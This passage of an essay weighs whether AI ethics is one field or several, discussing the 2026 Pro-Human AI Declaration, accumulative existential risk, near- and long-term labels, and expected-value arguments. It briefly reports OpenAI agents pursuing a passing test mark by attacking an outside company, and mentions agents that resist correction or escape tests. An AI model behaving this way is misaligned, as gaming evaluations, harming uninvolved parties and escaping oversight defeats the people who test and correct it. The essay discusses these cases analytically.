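Roytburg and Miller consider the barriers more social than intellectual, and propose ways to lower them. Researchers could develop tests that measure both a model's fairness and its resistance to misuse. Conferences could require technical and social scientists to write together. Safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help audit it for bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting affected people could help decide whose values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller presented the study to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both communities, but noted that even its call for papers puts the subjects in separate tracks. They also cite broad support for the 2023 pause as a sign of common ground, which is hard to reconcile with the reply from Gebru and her colleagues.

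The Future of Life Institute has tried a political route. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in an open letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". Its most ambitious attempt is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the declaration came out of a private meeting in New Orleans that January of about 90 people, including union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics. The least popular position had the support of 94 per cent of those present.

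By late November more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the safety community, among the early signatories. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also signed. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

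The declaration combines demands from both sides of the 2023 exchange. It repeats the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence and would require an off-switch in powerful systems. It also opposes AI monopolies, demands rights over personal data, and would hold companies liable for harm. Its only rule on war is that AI must not control weapons of mass destruction, although one participant told Nguyen that the meeting had quickly agreed on limits for lethal autonomous weapons.

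More surprisingly, none of the principles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness between groups, the subject of much of the ethics community's best-known work. The published accounts do not explain why. A coalition that includes both Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America may have left out one of the main topics of data ethics because its members found it easier to agree on protecting children than on racial inequality.

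### Who stayed out

The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests had eventually dominated the discussion at other events. This was a change from 2017, when Altman, Musk and other industry leaders endorsed the institute's Asilomar principles. The 2023 argument was largely between two groups of researchers, whereas the broad coalition behind the declaration opposes the companies.

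News reports name no ethics researcher who refused to sign, and those whose names are missing may simply not have been asked. A signature also does not imply agreement with the safety community's view of the future. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the community's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page by the campaign group Ekō, gathers support for the same text mainly by citing surveillance, children and the power of billionaires. People can reasonably support an off-switch for any of these reasons, but they may disagree once legislators have to choose which demand to meet first.

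Organised labour came closest to a public refusal. The institute first listed the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as a signatory, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. In its own statement, the Tech Institute supported "the spirit of the Principles", added demands about collective bargaining, copyright and discriminatory uses of AI, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Gebru and her colleagues had made much the same objection in 2023, when the pause letter proposed giving society time to adapt.

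## Arguments for one field and for several

Whether the ethics of AI is one field or several depends on how much of what works for one problem also works for others. Neither the dispute of 2023 nor the coalition of 2026 shows which it is.

### The same systems and companies

The simplest reason to treat these topics as one field is that the same products and companies appear in several of them. Claude helped to rank targets in Iran and was at the centre of a dispute about surveillance, and a vendor could adapt a similar model to sort job applications. Knowing how such a model fails in one use helps an inspector examine the others.

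But several of the cases don't involve a large model. COMPAS is a statistical score that doesn't use technology from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, uses tax software to show how loose the term "AI" is. Tax software follows rules that people write by hand and have to rewrite when the tax code changes. If it counts as AI, the term covers decades-old technology; otherwise, much of what people blame on AI is ordinary automation.

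When the same supplier makes a hiring tool and a targeting program, that is a good reason for the same inspector to examine both, though the inspector would still have to ask different questions about each.

### Causes that recur

A better argument for one field is that the harms have, to some extent, the same causes. Developers often give a system an objective that is only close to what they want. COMPAS predicts arrests because nobody has a record of every offence. The hiring company pymetrics looked for applicants who resembled current employees, who may not be the best people for the job. OpenAI's agents pursued a passing mark and attacked a company that had no part in the test.

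Opacity and weak accountability recur as well. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI. They take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified an underlying cause in researchers building AI for its own sake. As long as they do, he argued, people who worry about short-term issues and people who worry about long-term ones will both struggle.

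Some methods have already moved from one problem to another. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers who worried about social harms wanted models that people could understand, and researchers who worry about existential risk now examine the inside of models for similar reasons. This is the best evidence for a single field, because people are using the same tools on both kinds of problem.

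However, the causes are common outside AI. Schools teach to the test, and companies kept formulas secret long before machine learning. One word can also cover two different problems. Northpointe knew how its score worked but would not tell Loomis, and a court could have ordered it to. A court order could not produce a full explanation of how a large language model works, because nobody has one. Concentrated power often has none of these causes, since a system that gives one person control of an army may be doing what its designers intended.

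### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a closer connection. Most writers on existential risk imagine what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which one very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

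Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made people distrust the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals control networks of badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No machine planned any of this, and none of the earlier harms could have ended civilisation alone.

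In a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, the harm would come from a single system with access to nearly every part of society, and each gain in resources would help that system gain more. In an accumulative catastrophe, separate systems would damage separate sectors, and the damage would spread through the links between them. Gradual disempowerment differs from an accumulative catastrophe because it could happen while the electricity stayed on and the economy grew.

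If Kasirzadeh is right, a privacy regulator and a safety researcher may be working on different stages of one process. But she thinks decisive and accumulative risks need different institutions. She favors central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she favors many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system.

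She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. That connectedness makes a crisis more likely to spread, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Connections also carry vaccines and aid, and the pandemic did not end in collapse. The weaker version of the hypothesis she mentions, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, is much easier to defend.

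Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is realistic, and she recommends simulations and a search for early warning signs. Until researchers find those signs, almost any series of bad events fits the hypothesis, and regulators cannot use it to decide which harm to tackle first.

The hypothesis would not unite the whole subject even if it were true. Loomis's complaint about a secret formula would be just as valid in a world in no danger of collapse. If injustices mattered mainly as steps towards a catastrophe, officials could ignore any injustice that was certain to stay small.

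### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Many writers divide the subject by date, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, but into just two parts, near-term and long-term. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, think it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain part of what goes wrong. People who use these labels run together four distinctions:

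- Capabilities: does the problem come from existing AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: do the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large is the possible harm?

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near on one scale and far on another, as some problems in earlier sections show.

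| Problem | AI it requires | When the effects come | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret risk score in a court | Existing | Now | Well documented | Serious for each defendant |
| Surveillance of a whole population | Mostly existing | Now, and perhaps for generations | Feasible, with uncertain political effects | Everyone in a country |
| Autonomous weapons | Existing | Now, and in later arms races | First deaths reported | From a few deaths to very many |
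| Superintelligence beyond control | Far more advanced | Unknown, and possibly permanent | Disputed | Everyone |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure problems like surveillance, where existing technology could have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected problems that combine the two, and most of their own work is on such problems.

Labels such as "near-term" also make people misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how useful it is to work on the problem now. "Near-term" is also a little insulting because it can suggest that someone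 is short-sighted, although bias, one of the problems given that label, will probably be with us for decades.

Separating the four distinctions does not end the disagreement. The most extreme dangers are often the least certain, so a researcher with limited time has to accept less certainty to work on more extreme dangers, or the reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that people disagree on moral questions, such as whether we owe more to those alive now than to future generations, or more to those who are worst off. Their analysis is a good reason to stop dividing the subject by date, but it leaves open whether other divisions are better.

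### Moral standards that contradict each other

The most obvious alternative is to divide the subject by moral theory. Data ethics relies heavily on fairness between people. Questions about power concern legitimacy, military use falls under the ethics of war, and decisions about superintelligence must be made without reliable probabilities.

The variety of problems in AI ethics is only weak evidence that it should be split into several fields. Medical ethics covers questions as different as consent, the sale of organs and the rationing of scarce treatment, yet few people want to break it up. The argument for splitting is stronger where a correct standard for one problem gives the wrong answer to another. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may sometimes order an attack that she knows will kill bystanders, but a judge may not knowingly imprison one innocent person, however many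 crimes that would prevent. Someone who applied the judge's rule to war would have to condemn nearly every war. Applying the commander's rule in court would be worse, because it would allow officials to sacrifice innocent defendants whenever the public gained enough.

These conflicts show that nobody can apply the whole moral standard of one strand to another. But one person can still learn both standards, and someone who knows both is less likely to confuse them.

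### A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone

Deep uncertainty causes trouble of its own, because some arguments for giving priority to existential risk multiply a very small probability by an enormous number of lives. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two projects. A vaccination programme will certainly save 1,000 people. Research on controlling AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise kill all eight billion people on Earth. The expected value of the research is the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them:

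8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

By this measure the research is eight times as good as the vaccines, although in 999,999 cases out of a million it saves nobody.

The same calculation is uncontroversial in other settings. Kasirzadeh gives the example of an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. An insurer who covers thousands of consultations will pay out close to that average for each one, but humanity can die out only once, so there is no average to rely on.

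Some philosophers refuse to rank projects by such sums because the stakes can always grow faster than the probability shrinks. If we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future, a chance of one in ten billion is worth 10,000 lives and beats the vaccines too. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. Pascal hardly believes him, so the mugger raises the reward until the sum favours handing over the wallet. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, on that theory, a tiny chance always wins when the possible outcome is good enough.

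The probability is also usually a guess. The two projects are equally good if the research has a one-in-eight-million chance of success. If the chance is one in 100 million, the research saves only 80 lives in expectation, and the vaccines are much better. Nobody could distinguish between these chances by experiment for an event that has never happened.

Another objection is that the calculation is unfair. It adds up very small improvements in the prospects of billions of people and weighs the total against the lives of 1,000 people who will certainly die without the vaccine. If a choice has to be justifiable to each person separately, those 1,000 people have a much stronger claim.

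Rejecting the sums also creates a problem, however. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Suppose a regulator ignores anything below one in a million, and a better brake would reduce each driver's yearly risk of death by one in two million. She would ignore the benefit to each driver, even though the brake would save about 150 lives a year among 300 million drivers. She can avoid this by considering all the drivers together. But then someone will ask her to consider all the projects to prevent extinction together, and their combined chance of success might exceed the threshold.

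Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a more general difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. To adapt their reasoning to the vaccines, most people would exchange the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. They might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving 100,000, and so on. If each exchange keeps 99 per cent of the previous probability, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in a million after 1,375 exchanges. The number of lives becomes absurdly large long before that, but the logical problem remains. Anyone who prefers saving the original 1,000 lives to the final gamble must either say which exchange was a mistake or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

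The paradox matters less to AI policy than one might expect. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity may be wrong, but it isn't tiny, and a government that accepted his estimate would not need to count trillions of future people before taking precautions. A donor still faces the difficulty, because even if the danger is large, one research grant may change it by less than one in a million. In this respect, work on superintelligence is more like preparing for rare pandemics or nuclear war than like auditing a hiring program.

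### Different experts and institutions

A lawyer who knows the Geneva Conventions may know nothing about how competition law defines a market, and lawyers in either field usually can't test a language model. Courts, competition authorities, disarmament conferences and AI laboratories work by different rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in at least half a dozen academic disciplines besides philosophy and computer science discuss AI ethics, and philosophers need a better division of labour with them.

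But if specialists divide the work, someone still has to look after the connections. Kasirzadeh criticises a "risk fragmentation problem", in which each group of specialists tracks its own dangers and nobody notices those that fall between groups, such as surveillance software that moves from an intelligence service to the police. The institutions are also partly historical accidents. The AI Act's military exclusion, for example, stems from treaty limits. Differences in expertise are therefore a strong argument for specialists but only a moderate one for separate fields.

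### Answering a question about power with a bias audit

Critics of a single label have a more political worry. If "AI ethics" covers both fairness and corporate power, a company can seem to answer a question about its power by presenting evidence that its product is fair. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for most of a country's employers, and a legislator asks whether any company should have that position. The vendor publishes an audit showing that it recommends men and women at nearly equal rates, and announces that its product meets ethical standards. The audit may be accurate, but it doesn't address whether one company should screen most of the country's applicants.

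The record of companies' internal ethics bodies gives little reason to trust them to raise the harder question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that large AI firms typically had ethics or safety committees but dismantled most of them in the 2020s. This evidence is indirect, since a company may close a committee for many reasons. Workday's statement in *Mobley* that it tests its tools for bias was a proper answer to an accusation of bias.

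Using several labels would give a vendor a different way to avoid the question. It could tell the ethics regulator that its size is a matter for competition law, and tell the competition authority that it has not abused its position. The legislator would be no better off, and with one label or several, somebody has to check what the audit assessed.

### Wrongs that are not risks

One can also treat the whole subject as a matter of risk, as the EU's AI Act largely does. Vincent Müller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives five reasons against framing all of AI ethics this way. Some moral considerations do not concern consequences. Where consequences do matter, people still have to argue about how to evaluate them. Technical work on avoiding risks is not itself ethics. Some bad consequences are already happening, so they are no longer risks. Finally, a list of dangers does not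 describe what kind of future we should want.

The point about consequences is the most important for dividing the field. If an official secretly reads a stranger's messages, finds nothing and tells nobody, the stranger's life goes on as before, but the official has still wronged her. Similarly, if a court refuses to hear a defendant but happens to give him the right sentence, he still has grounds for complaint, even though a hearing would not have changed the sentence.

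A defender of the risk approach could count each violation of a right as a bad consequence. But then a large enough benefit to other people could outweigh the violation, and many people think of rights as protection against this kind of trade-off. Even so, Müller's objection counts only against making risk the whole subject. A single field could include both rights and risks, as medical ethics does.

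Müller also suggests that a problem belongs to ethics only if it is unclear what is right, which narrows the ethical part of the superintelligence debate. Fraud and murder do not qualify, because everyone already knows they are wrong. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether extinction is likely, which is a question for computer science and forecasting. The ethical questions are how much people today should give up to reduce the danger, and whether a company may expose everyone to it without asking.

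### Three positions in between

Some authors avoid the choice between one field and several. Müller suggests thinking of AI ethics as a grid, with moral issues along one side and technologies along the other. The rows might be privacy, fairness and responsibility, and the columns might be risk scores, language models and drones. The box for privacy and drones would include an army's use of phone records to find targets. The grid allows for specialists in a row or a column, and it can reveal boxes that nobody is studying. It is less useful when two moral issues conflict over the same system, because it doesn't rank them. It also has no single box for a company whose power comes from supplying all the technologies.

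In *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security* (2022), the law scholar Ebrahim Afsah doubts that security problems need a new framework, arguing that most of them fall under existing law, which is adaptable enough. He cites Yoram Dinstein's history of the submarine. Its use in the First World War led to frantic calls for new international rules, but states eventually settled for restating that the existing rules also applied to submarines. On this view, military AI belongs with the rest of the law of war, and classing it as AI adds little.

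That fits the reported use of Lavender, where the existing rules on distinction and precaution already cover what seems to have gone wrong. But one of Afsah's premises was that a human always made, approved or could override the decision to fire, even with fully autonomous weapons, and that was apparently not true of the drone in Zaporizhzhia. His view is also less convincing for surveillance at home, if Anthropic was right that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Four years before the break-in at Hugging Face, he called the danger from superintelligence real "but perhaps overdrawn".

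A third proposal, made by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *AI Safety for Everyone*, is to keep one field, AI safety, but have it include every kind of failure, as aviation safety does. They warn that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, engineers with other motives may feel excluded, and people who doubt that danger may oppose useful precautions. They reviewed 383 papers, chosen from nearly 2,800, and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as corrupted images that a program misreads, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including agents that resist correction.

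The search partly determined this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many about robustness. They acknowledge that the search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use, which could rule out a study of a single court's risk score. The review is still good evidence that many people work on AI safety without writing about extinction.

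Aviation engineers try to keep an aircraft from crashing, whether it carries tourists or bombs. The proposed broad field of AI safety could similarly include both a hiring program that misreads unusual applications and an agent that escapes its test. It would offer much less guidance on a surveillance system that worked perfectly, unless it also took up the political questions that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave for future research.
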